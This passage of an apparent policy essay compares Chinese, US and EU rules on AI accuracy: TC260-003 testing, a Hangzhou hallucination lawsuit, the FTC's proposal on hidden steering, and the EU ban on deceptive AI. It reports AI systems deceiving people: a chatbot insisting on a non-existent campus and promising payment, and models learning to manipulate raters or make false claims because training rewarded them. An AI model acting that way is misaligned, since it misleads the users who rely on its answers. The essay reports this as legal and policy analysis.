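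Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the ‘Interim Administrative Provisions’*, attribute the relaxed wording to such criticism. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies whose comments appear to have influenced the final text. Sun and Zeng describe the change as a shift from obligations about outcomes to obligations about conduct.

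Competition with the United States gave the companies' objections more force. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from the German research institute MERICS, explains that American export controls had already made it harder for Chinese firms to obtain advanced chips. A rule that also restricted their training data would have set them back further. Six other government bodies, including the science and industry ministries, joined the CAC in issuing the final measures. Wang Liming, a prominent Chinese legal scholar, argued that falling behind technologically was a greater danger to China than the other risks of AI. These explanations fit the timing and the changes in the text, but they are largely inferred from the comments the regulator received.

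### Inaccurate content and prohibited content

An inaccurate answer is not necessarily illegal under the final measures. Article 4(1) requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It also prohibits content such as calls for subversion or separatism, the promotion of terrorism, and false and harmful information. The draft had banned false information without requiring harm. The final ban probably does not cover a chatbot's error about the year a university was founded, which does little harm, but it probably covers an invented report that a bank has collapsed, which could cause a run on the bank's deposits.

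A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities. No article requires a provider to correct an answer that is merely inaccurate, although users can complain about it. Under the draft, such a complaint would have started the three-month period for retraining.

Article 4(1) can also prohibit true statements, because it bans content that harms the nation's image and makes no exception for accurate reports. A chatbot that correctly described a serious government failure could therefore satisfy the accuracy clause and still break the law.

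Article 7(4), the training-data clause, deals with accuracy at an earlier stage. Better data should reduce some errors, especially ones a model copies from unreliable pages, but Kalai and colleagues showed that even perfect data would not prevent all errors.

### How providers test their models

A provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before offering a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out the assessment method. A provider can test its own model or hire another organisation to do it, and submits the report when it files. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the document, along with universities and state bodies.

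TC260-003 divides 31 risks into five groups. The provider writes a bank of test questions that covers all of them, with a recommended minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to the core socialist values, including subversion, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information | 8 | 50 | 400 |
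| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of special services: inaccurate content and unhelpful content | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The whole bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, so the provider can choose the topics of at least 870 of them. The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model. To pass, the model must give answers free of all 31 risks at least 90% of the time. It must reach this rate in three separate checks, by people, by keyword search and by classification software.

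Only the last group lists factual inaccuracy as a risk in its own right. This group covers services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and automatic control. Even for these services, an answer counts as inaccurate only if it is grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception". The risk of false and harmful information applies to every service, but it does not cover harmless errors.

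The single pass rate weakens the accuracy test further. Suppose a medical chatbot's bank has 2,000 questions, of which only the minimum 20 are about inaccuracy. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of these. The chatbot could get all ten dangerously wrong and still pass if no more than 90 of its other answers contained one of the risks. A provider could include many more medical questions, but the minimums don't require it to.

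A high overall score can hide political failures in the same way, but TC260-003 has an additional test for sensitive subjects. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the first two groups of risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more. To discourage excessive caution, the standard also has the provider write roughly 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and geography. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these.

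This second set of questions could encourage hallucination, because it measures only whether the model answers, so a wrong answer counts the same as a right one. A chatbot that gives a made-up date for a Tang dynasty battle has answered, whereas one that responds "I don't know" may be marked as refusing. The test therefore rewards guessing even more than the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

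TC260-003 requires providers of general chatbots to use technical measures to reduce errors and bring content closer to scientific knowledge and mainstream perception. Providers must document these measures, but they do not have to meet a specific error rate. The document also calls on providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, but it sets no test for this.

The rules for training data also treat inaccurate content less strictly than illegal content. Providers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that does not include ordinary factual mistakes. When reviewers check material that staff have labelled to improve the model's abilities, they send inaccurate items back for correction, but they must discard the whole batch if they find illegal content.

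In April 2025 China issued a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The prefix GB/T marks it as a recommended standard. The figures given here come from the 2024 document.

### The chatbot that promised compensation

A Hangzhou case showed what the accuracy clause means for a user who receives a false answer. On 29 June 2025, a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that the campus was real and promised to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its answer was wrong. After he showed it admissions information from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

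He sued the company that had developed the chatbot for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim and announced the ruling on 29 December 2025. Neither side appealed. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the fullest press account, calls the case China's first over an AI hallucination. It was published by 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in the court's province.

The court held that the promise of compensation did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise itself or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer, and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated. The court also thought people could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. This reasoning may not protect a shop whose chatbot promises a refund, because a shop uses its chatbot to tell customers its terms. Air Canada had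 to pay for its chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares, although the ground was negligence.

The court required proof of fault under the Civil Code for the false answer itself. The man had argued that the error misled him, made him miss the chance to apply and left him with the expense of checking the facts. Because these losses were purely financial, the court held that he had to show that the company had breached a duty of care. It refused to apply the stricter rules on defective products, reasoning that a general chatbot has no specific purpose against which its quality can be checked, that its words are not usually highly dangerous, and that its provider cannot foresee or control every answer. The court added that strict liability could hold back the industry.

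It then set out what a careful provider must do:

- It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, with a more specific warning when someone's important interests are at stake.
- It must use the industry's usual techniques to improve accuracy, such as retrieval.

The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the conversation, and it used retrieval. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court relied on Article 4(5) to explain why the law does not guarantee correct answers. The court said the company could not feasibly check its answers to every possible question. It would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship.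 China has since issued separate rules for human-like AI services.

According to Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, the ruling distinguishes two kinds of duty. The provider owes a duty of result for content that the law prohibits, so generating such content is enough to establish fault. For accuracy, it owes only a duty to use reasonable means. The draft's strict approach has therefore survived in Chinese law, but for illegal content rather than inaccurate content. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, similarly describes the Chinese courts as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic on accuracy.

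Cheng approved of the distinction because no current technique can eliminate hallucinations. A senior judge of the court, surnamed Xiao, defended the fault standard, arguing that courts can raise it as technology improves, whereas heavy liability early on might discourage innovation. Xiao also advised the public to treat chatbots as aids to writing and research, not as authorities, and to check their output.

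These are good reasons not to punish every error, but they do not establish whether this error was excusable. The correct information was on the university's website, and the chatbot kept insisting on its answer after the user challenged it. Under the standard Evans and colleagues propose, evaluators would have asked whether comparable systems would have found or admitted the mistake. The Hangzhou court instead asked whether the company had installed the usual safeguards. A provider can pass that test with retrieval that works badly, unless the court also examines how often the retrieval fails.

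The case was a poor test of the fault standard because the man produced no evidence of loss, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions about where to apply. He would probably have lost under strict liability too, since a claimant must normally prove that the defendant caused damage even when fault is irrelevant. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers consider it an open question what providers must do to protect users, particularly children and other vulnerable people, from hallucinations that cause serious harm.

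### Acceptability and truth

China has shown that a government can legally require accuracy without forcing chatbots off the market. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect. Compliance was feasible partly because the final version required much less than the draft.

Critics see the regime mainly as an extension of censorship. Paul Triolo, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued in the DigiChina collection that China's older, keyword-based controls would not work on chatbots, so the regulator was pushing companies towards "political alignment". Companies would have to train models not to give sensitive answers. MERICS agrees that censorship is a large part of the regulator's purpose but warns that it is not the only one. Chinese officials also worry about scams and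 AI-generated drug prescriptions, which are dangerous because the information is false.

The test questions support this mixed view. The minimum number of questions is higher for discrimination than for the core socialist values, a category that covers terrorism and pornography as well as political dissent. But only 20 of the bank's 2,000 questions have to cover inaccuracy. A model's score therefore measures whether its answers are acceptable to the authorities much more than whether they are true.

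Where the tests do consider accuracy, they use "mainstream perception" as one benchmark. This is mostly harmless for questions about chemistry or the dose of a common medicine, where the mainstream view is usually right. But it is a bad measure of truth in politics and recent history because the state influences which views become mainstream, which is a risk with any official test of truth.

There is little evidence that the accuracy clause has made Chinese models more reliable than others. *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, a University of Hong Kong study, tested how well 37 Chinese and American models avoided hallucinations. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro did best among the Chinese models but was well behind the leaders. The ranking cannot isolate the effect of the law, because the developers also differed in their access to chips. Newer models have since replaced many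 of those tested.

TC260's method could measure accuracy better with fairly small changes. Providers could set aside several hundred questions with answers that anyone can check, such as drug doses, legal deadlines and university admissions rules, and give them a separate pass mark. Then a good score on other subjects could not make up for factual errors. The test would also need to count "I don't know" separately from both errors and refusals on political grounds, so that these answers do not lower a model's score.

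## Truth-seeking and undisclosed steering in US federal policy

US federal agencies may buy a language model only under a contract that requires the model to be "truth-seeking". The FTC has separately proposed to treat a company as deceptive if it secretly steers its AI system away from the accurate answers users expect. Both policies grew out of executive orders in which President Trump objected to what his administration sees as ideological bias in AI. Neither policy requires as much as its language about truth suggests, and a company can comply with both even if its system gives some false answers.

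### The truth-seeking condition for federal purchases

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It instructs agencies, not companies, so it reaches AI vendors only through the contracts they sign. The order sets out two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A language model "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
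- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

Taken literally, the first principle imposes a strict duty on a model's outputs. It makes no exception for errors that no current model could have recognised, whereas the standard proposed by Evans and colleagues would excuse them. It also requires more than narrow truthfulness, because a model that stated a true but poorly supported claim without a caveat would violate the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty.

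The White House's Office of Management and Budget had to turn these principles into contract terms. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write both into every new contract for a language model. The memorandum covers any language model an agency buys, whatever its intended use. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they extend them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

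Every vendor has to supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that needs more information can request, for example, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before any user's question), the results of tests for political bias, or scores for honesty and accuracy on ambiguous questions. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with non-federal government rules, which would include those of Colorado or the European Union. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

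These are disclosure duties owed to the buyer. Vought sets no minimum score for accuracy, so an agency has to judge from the documents whether a model is truth-seeking. A false answer alone does not end a contract, but agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach they have identified.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

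The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff dated 8 May, includes a clause for contracts that involve AI. The clause defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". A system can meet this definition and still make mistakes. The contractor warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, such as selected data sources, suitable tests and safeguards against invented content.

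If an engineer at the department asks the system for a coolant's boiling point and gets the wrong figure, that error alone does not put the contractor in breach of the clause. If the system makes such mistakes repeatedly and the department notifies the contractor, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense, within a period the two sides agree on. If the contractor materially fails to comply, the department can demand a corrective plan. The department cannot withhold payment, suspend part of the system or consider ending the contract unless that step fails.

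The clause therefore imposes mainly a conduct duty, supported by disclosure. China's regulator similarly weakened its rule when it replaced a requirement that content be true with a requirement to take effective measures. But a purchasing contract can be stricter than a general law, because the buyer knows what it needs the system to do. The Energy Department's letter also tells staff to test systems before using them and to set minimum accuracy thresholds in each contract, though it leaves the figures to the contract. For example, a contract requiring the system to answer 98% of coolant questions correctly would impose an output duty on the system as a whole, and the department's engineers could check the answers.

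The clause does not yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. Only the government can use the clause's remedies, so a member of the public who receives a false answer from an agency's chatbot has no remedy under it.

A clause for use across many agencies is still under discussion. The General Services Administration, which makes purchasing arrangements for the rest of the government, published a draft in March 2026 and a revision on 17 June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Industry had objected strongly to the first version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new one requires the government to give a contractor written notice and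 a chance to correct a breach before terminating the contract for cause.

### The FTC's argument about undisclosed steering

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, the date of Vought's memorandum. The order directed the FTC to explain how the FTC Act overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The agency responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposal approved 2–0, according to its announcement (FTC 2026). The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the official text of the proposal, appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41,638).

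The public had until 31 July to comment. After that date, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had not said when it might adopt a final policy, and it appears not to have adopted one by early October 2026. A final statement would explain how the FTC intends to apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, the existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but would create no new legal obligations.

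The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the objectives they set, or would ordinarily expect, without hidden objectives distorting its answers.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other objective, at the expense of the output, is likely to mislead them.
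4. This is material, because people choose a system according to how well they think it will serve them.
5. The company has therefore deceived consumers under Section 5, whatever its motive.
6. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it to that extent.

Steps 2 to 5 apply the FTC's 1983 test of deception. Much of the evidence for step 1 comes from advertising. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) lists some of the slogans the agency relies on, such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to early 2021, and his comment is among the most detailed criticisms of the proposal. For step 2, the FTC cites a figure that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

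The FTC's example of steering is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what it regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this. It also exempts cybersecurity restrictions on a system's answers and refusals to produce speech that the Constitution does not protect.

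In the proposal, the FTC goes further than in its earlier AI cases by inferring a promise about what the developer was trying to achieve. The earlier cases mostly concerned specific claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The agency could disprove those claims by showing that the product did not work as advertised.

### The system's aim and the truth of its answers

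The FTC does not have to show that any particular answer was false, because the alleged deception concerns the system's aim. The FTC's examples involve ideology, but its reasoning also covers commercial motives. The table applies that reasoning to a hypothetical travel assistant whose maker advertises that it finds the best hotel for each user.

| What happens | Is the answer true? | Deceptive on the FTC's theory? |
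|---|---|---|
| The assistant hallucinates a swimming pool at a hotel that has none | No | No, because the error comes from the limits of the technology |
| The company has secretly trained it to favour hotels that pay commission, and it calls a worse hotel the best match | No | Yes |
| The company has trained it in the same way, but the hotel that pays happens to be the best match | Yes | Probably, because the company still misled the user about how the assistant chooses |
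| A prominent notice on every results page explains that hotels paying commission come first | It may be misleading on its own | No |

The first user may arrive expecting to swim and have no claim under this theory. The third user gets the right hotel, but the company has misled her about how it chose the hotel.

Under the FTC's proposal, a company may avoid deception by truthfully describing its model's aims, according to an extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The company must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those that consumers requested or would otherwise expect. The law firm BCLP reads the proposal the same way in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), noting that the FTC emphasises disclosure and does not prohibit steering outright.

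The proposed standard is therefore a duty to disclose the system's aims rather than a duty about its outputs, since the FTC would allow a company to run a heavily steered system as long as users knew about the steering. It applies to how the provider designs and describes the product, and individual answers matter mainly as evidence of that conduct.

The company has to disclose that it designed the system to favour certain answers, which is more specific than the Italian warnings about hallucinations. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the notice has to be more prominent and persistent the further a system departs from what people expect.

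This could still change AI systems' answers. Few companies would want a permanent notice above the chat box stating that accuracy is not their first priority. Many would find it easier to stop steering, or to stop doing anything that the FTC might call steering. Companies might also drop useful adjustments for safety or fairness, because the proposal does not clearly distinguish them from the kind it condemns.

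### The conflict with Colorado

Colorado passed one of the first broad American laws on discrimination by AI systems. Its original Artificial Intelligence Act imposed a wide duty on companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, according to Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy*. A disparate impact occurs when a procedure that doesn't explicitly distinguish between groups, such as men and women, still produces worse results for one of them. Executive Order 14365 named the Act as a law that might force AI models to produce false results.

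The AI company xAI sued to block the Act on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side that month, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the Act. The legislature replaced the Act in May with Senate Bill 26-189, which gives people new rights and information when automated systems make decisions about them. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

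The FTC acknowledges that Colorado substantially revised its law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns", PPC Land reports. Under the new law, a developer can be liable for discrimination resulting from its customers' use of the product. The FTC argues that a developer might protect itself by making its system's answers less accurate without disclosing it. The law does not order companies to state anything false, so this argument is a prediction about how they will respond.

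### A hiring model adjusted to reduce disparate impact

Suppose a developer sells a tool that ranks job applicants by predicting which ones managers would rate highly after a year. The developer trained it on past employees' files. An employer uses it to choose 100 people from 500 men and 500 women, and it picks 65 men and 35 women. Worried about liability in Colorado, the developer adjusts the scores, and the tool now picks 52 men and 48 women. Thirteen women have replaced 13 men whom the original tool ranked higher.

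On the FTC's view, the developer has suppressed an accurate result, even if it did so to obey state law. The employer paid for a tool that finds the best candidates, and the developer secretly gave it a second objective. The developer could have avoided the problem by clearly disclosing the adjustment to the employer. It might have to inform applicants as well, since Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that disclosure may need to reach people on whom a company uses the system, such as employees.

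The theory is strongest if the developer advertised that the tool ranked people only by predicted performance. It is much weaker if the employer asked for the adjustment, or if any sensible employer would expect one. Many employers want a hiring tool that reduces their risk of being sued for discrimination. An employer that knows about the adjustment and wants it has not been deceived, even if some applicants object.

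Federal policy does not always oppose such adjustments. The Department of Energy requires its contractors to test AI systems for demographic as well as ideological bias. If the department finds material, systematic bias, the contractor must propose and carry out a remedy, which can include changing the model. The FTC could reconcile this with its theory because the department knows about the change. But the clause treats correcting demographic bias as part of making a system trustworthy, while the FTC's proposal presents it mainly as a threat to accuracy.

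### What "accurate" means for a prediction

The FTC's account of the hiring tool assumes that the original ranking was more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes this, arguing that the agency ignores more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems. The FTC itself took a different view in the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which it issued with the Justice Department and other federal agencies. The statement explained that unrepresentative data, past discrimination and other data errors can skew a system's results. Correcting for such errors can make a system more accurate.

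Whether it does so depends on what the tool is supposed to predict. The table continues the example, using invented figures to compare the managers' ratings with the results of a work test that examiners marked without knowing who had taken it.

| | Original tool | Adjusted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women selected | 65 and 35 | 52 and 48 |
| Selected people whom managers rated highly after a year | 70 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
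| Selected people who did well on the blind test | 66 of 100 | 69 of 100 |

The adjustment made the tool slightly worse at predicting managers' ratings but slightly better at predicting blind test results, perhaps because managers underrated women. Real employers would struggle to produce either set of scores, since they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. The FTC cannot call the original ranking accurate until it specifies which outcome the tool should predict and shows that the outcome was measured fairly.

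Sayyed raises a related problem with ordinary chatbots. The FTC relies on evidence that people use them for advice about relationships, personal development and spirituality, but a question such as whether to leave a marriage has no single accurate answer. There are also many equally good ways to write a persuasive essay. He would limit the theory to things someone can check, such as whether a system used the sources it claimed to use or kept to a constraint the company had described.

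The FTC's best reply is that it can prove deception about a system's aim without finding the correct answer. If the developer advertised that its tool ranked applicants purely by managers' expected ratings, the hidden adjustment contradicts the advertisement, even if it improved the workforce. This reply succeeds where a company has made a specific promise. It does not support the broader claim that every provider has promised "the best output possible", because the agency must then decide what would have been better. It also does not justify the FTC's assumption in the Colorado example that an adjustment for fairness is a distortion.

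### Separating steering from ordinary training

Another objection is that developers steer all language models. Pretraining alone does not make a model truthful. It becomes more reliable because developers choose further training data, reward some answers over others and write instructions for it, so there is no unsteered version that could serve as a standard of accuracy. Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* argues that the FTC imagines a natural model that tells the truth until somebody interferes with it.

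This is right about how developers build models, but it does not make every design choice equivalent. A developer who rewards a model for giving the correct date of a battle serves the user's request, while one who rewards it for changing the date to suit a political story does not. Many choices between these are harder to classify, such as how much space to give a minority view or how firmly to discourage a risky medical decision. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line may be hard to draw, and Sayyed objects that a statement meant to give companies certainty should not base liability on such a line.

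Deliberate steering is also hard to prove. According to PYMNTS, the FTC has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one, and an AI system may give different answers to the same question. Suppose an investigator asks a chatbot 1,000 factual questions about politics and finds that 80 of its 100 errors favour one party. The pattern suggests bias but does not establish its cause. The developer may have steered the model deliberately, or the model may have learned the errors from newspapers in its training data.

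Besides the system's answers, investigators can examine the evidence a deliberate change leaves, such as system prompts, instructions to the people who rate answers, and internal messages explaining why the company wanted the change. In the hiring case, the FTC could compare the tool's rankings of the same files before and after the adjustment. It can also order companies to provide information without accusing them of anything, as it did with seven chatbot companies in 2025. Sayyed suggests using that power to find out whether hidden steering occurs at all. He notes that the FTC's main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single news report of an employee's remarks.

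Documents would settle the clearest cases, in which a company wrote that it was sacrificing accuracy for another goal. They would help less where developers disagreed about what accuracy required. If the hiring tool's engineers wrote that they were "correcting bias", the FTC might read this as an admission of steering, while the company might read it as an ordinary improvement. To decide between these readings, the agency would have to measure the change's effect on some agreed outcome.

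### What consumers expect

The argument also needs evidence about what people believe they are getting. Sayyed regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, vague praise that nobody takes as a factual claim. When an advertisement does not convey a meaning clearly on its face, the FTC's own rules require the agency to produce evidence, such as surveys, that reasonable consumers draw that meaning from it. Sayyed would require this evidence separately for each company. The figure about people not checking answers shows that they rely on AI systems, but not what they think the developer was aiming for. Someone may trust a chatbot's answer and also expect the chatbot to be polite, cautious and lawful.

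He also accuses the FTC of applying its principle selectively. The FTC lists equity and avoiding disparate impact as examples of hidden objectives, but exempts cybersecurity restrictions and some refusals without analysing whether consumers expect them. A user whose chatbot withholds an answer because of an undisclosed safety rule has also failed to get what she asked for. This selectivity is partly why Sayyed and the ACLU (2026) see a First Amendment problem. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations also signed, asks the agency to withdraw the proposal.

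The FTC could answer that consumers expect safety limits but not political ones. That may be true, and the agency could test it by showing survey respondents a company's actual advertisements and asking what they thought the system would do in particular situations. Employers buying a hiring tool might give different answers from people asking a chatbot about history, so the FTC would need evidence for each product. Its theory is strongest where a company has expressly claimed, for example, that its system is politically neutral, but has privately instructed it to favour one side.

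### Whether the FTC can override state law

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law when the two conflict. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state laws on AI, so the FTC relies on implied preemption. Courts find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. No court has yet ruled on the FTC's argument.

The preemption argument is hard to reconcile with the FTC's own account of disclosure. If a developer can avoid deception by telling customers about an adjustment, it can adjust its hiring tool for Colorado, tell employers what it has done, and comply with both Colorado's law and Section 5. As Sayyed puts it, Section 5 liability attaches to the mismatch between what a company represents and what it does, not to the design choice. Because the FTC treats disclosed steering leniently, most of the conflict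 that preemption depends on disappears.

The FTC might reply that disclosure is not always practical. A developer that sells through other companies may be unable to control what those companies tell applicants, and a notice strong enough to change people's expectations might drive customers away. These are real difficulties, but a law can make a product harder to sell without requiring anyone to deceive. The conflict would be much clearer if a state ordered companies to adjust their systems and also forbade them from telling users. Colorado's new law instead adds disclosure requirements.

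The claim is weaker still because it appears in a policy statement. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave limited weight to an agency's view on preemption that had not gone through the usual rulemaking process. Since 2024, courts have also interpreted federal statutes without deferring to agencies. To create a binding national rule on deceptive practices, the FTC would have to follow a procedure that includes advance notice, hearings and court review. The FTC has invited comments on its proposed statement, but this does not make the statement a rule.

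The agency can still bring individual cases and try to persuade judges of its interpretation. It would have a better chance with a narrower claim, which Sayyed also accepts, that obeying a state law is no defence to deceiving customers. If the developer tells employers that its hiring tool ranks applicants only by predicted performance while secretly adjusting the results for Colorado, the FTC can act against the false description without overriding Colorado's law. The developer could keep the adjustment once it told employers the truth.

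## Bans on particular kinds of deception by AI systems

Some laws forbid only certain deceptions by AI systems, such as a chatbot's claim to be human or to hold a nursing licence. Authorities can enforce these bans without deciding what is true on every subject. The broadest ban, in the EU's AI Act, covers any deceptive technique, but only if it distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. California, Texas and China have narrower bans.

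### The four conditions in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published guidelines that divide it into four conditions, all of which an authority has to establish:

1. A company puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
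3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

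The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act does not define deceptive techniques, but the guidelines describe them as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. One of their examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to scam someone. True information can also qualify if it is selected in a way that misleads.

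The objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the business using the system, or the system itself, since AI systems can pursue implicit objectives under the Act. If nobody had such an objective, the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. The guidelines follow EU consumer law, so an authority must prove only that the technique was likely to change behaviour, not that it did. The authority normally considers an average member of the group that the system affects, but it can consider a particular person if the system tailors its messages to each user.

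Harm is the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's guidelines list factors for judging whether it is significant, including how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count. The Commission acknowledges that psychological harm may build up slowly and is harder to measure, but it doesn't propose a method for measuring it.

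Suppose a shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a £120 coat is the last one in stock, and she buys it when she otherwise would not have. An unwanted coat is unlikely to count as significant harm, which is the threshold for the Article 5 ban. EU consumer law has no such threshold and might still apply. The Article 5 ban could apply if a chatbot used the same tactic to sell people investments that cost them their savings.

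### Deception that nobody intended

According to the Commission, the Article's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques can cover AI systems that learn to manipulate or deceive, even if no person intended them to. A system may learn to manipulate because its training data contains many examples of manipulation, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it higher ratings. It may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance.

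One example is a chatbot that a company offers to help people stay healthy, but that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. A user who follows the advice could have a heart attack. The Commission says the ban would cover this chatbot even if the provider never intended the behaviour, as long as the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent the harm.

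That qualification makes the ban more like a duty governing the provider's conduct. Under the guidelines, whether harm was reasonably likely depends partly on whether the provider could have foreseen it and what it did to prevent it. The guidelines also exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took appropriate precautions where significant harm was likely. Article 5(1)(a) contains no express defence for careful providers, so a court might be stricter. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

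Hallucinations test how far the ban extends, since they can deceive people with false information. The Commission nevertheless says that a system that hallucinates incidentally may fall outside the ban, given the limits of current technology. This is most likely if the provider:

- properly informed users about the system's limitations
- built in safeguards to minimise false output
- did not intend the system for sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections, and nobody deployed it there

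By this reasoning, a general chatbot that invents a quotation from Napoleon would not violate the ban. The same reasoning would not protect the provider of a medical chatbot that invents a dose, although an authority would still have to prove all four conditions.

The distinction depends on what "incidentally" means. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants made false product claims that look more like a learned technique than an accident, because training had rewarded those claims. A single transcript would rarely be enough to tell the two apart, so an authority would usually need to examine how the provider trained the system or find a pattern across many conversations.

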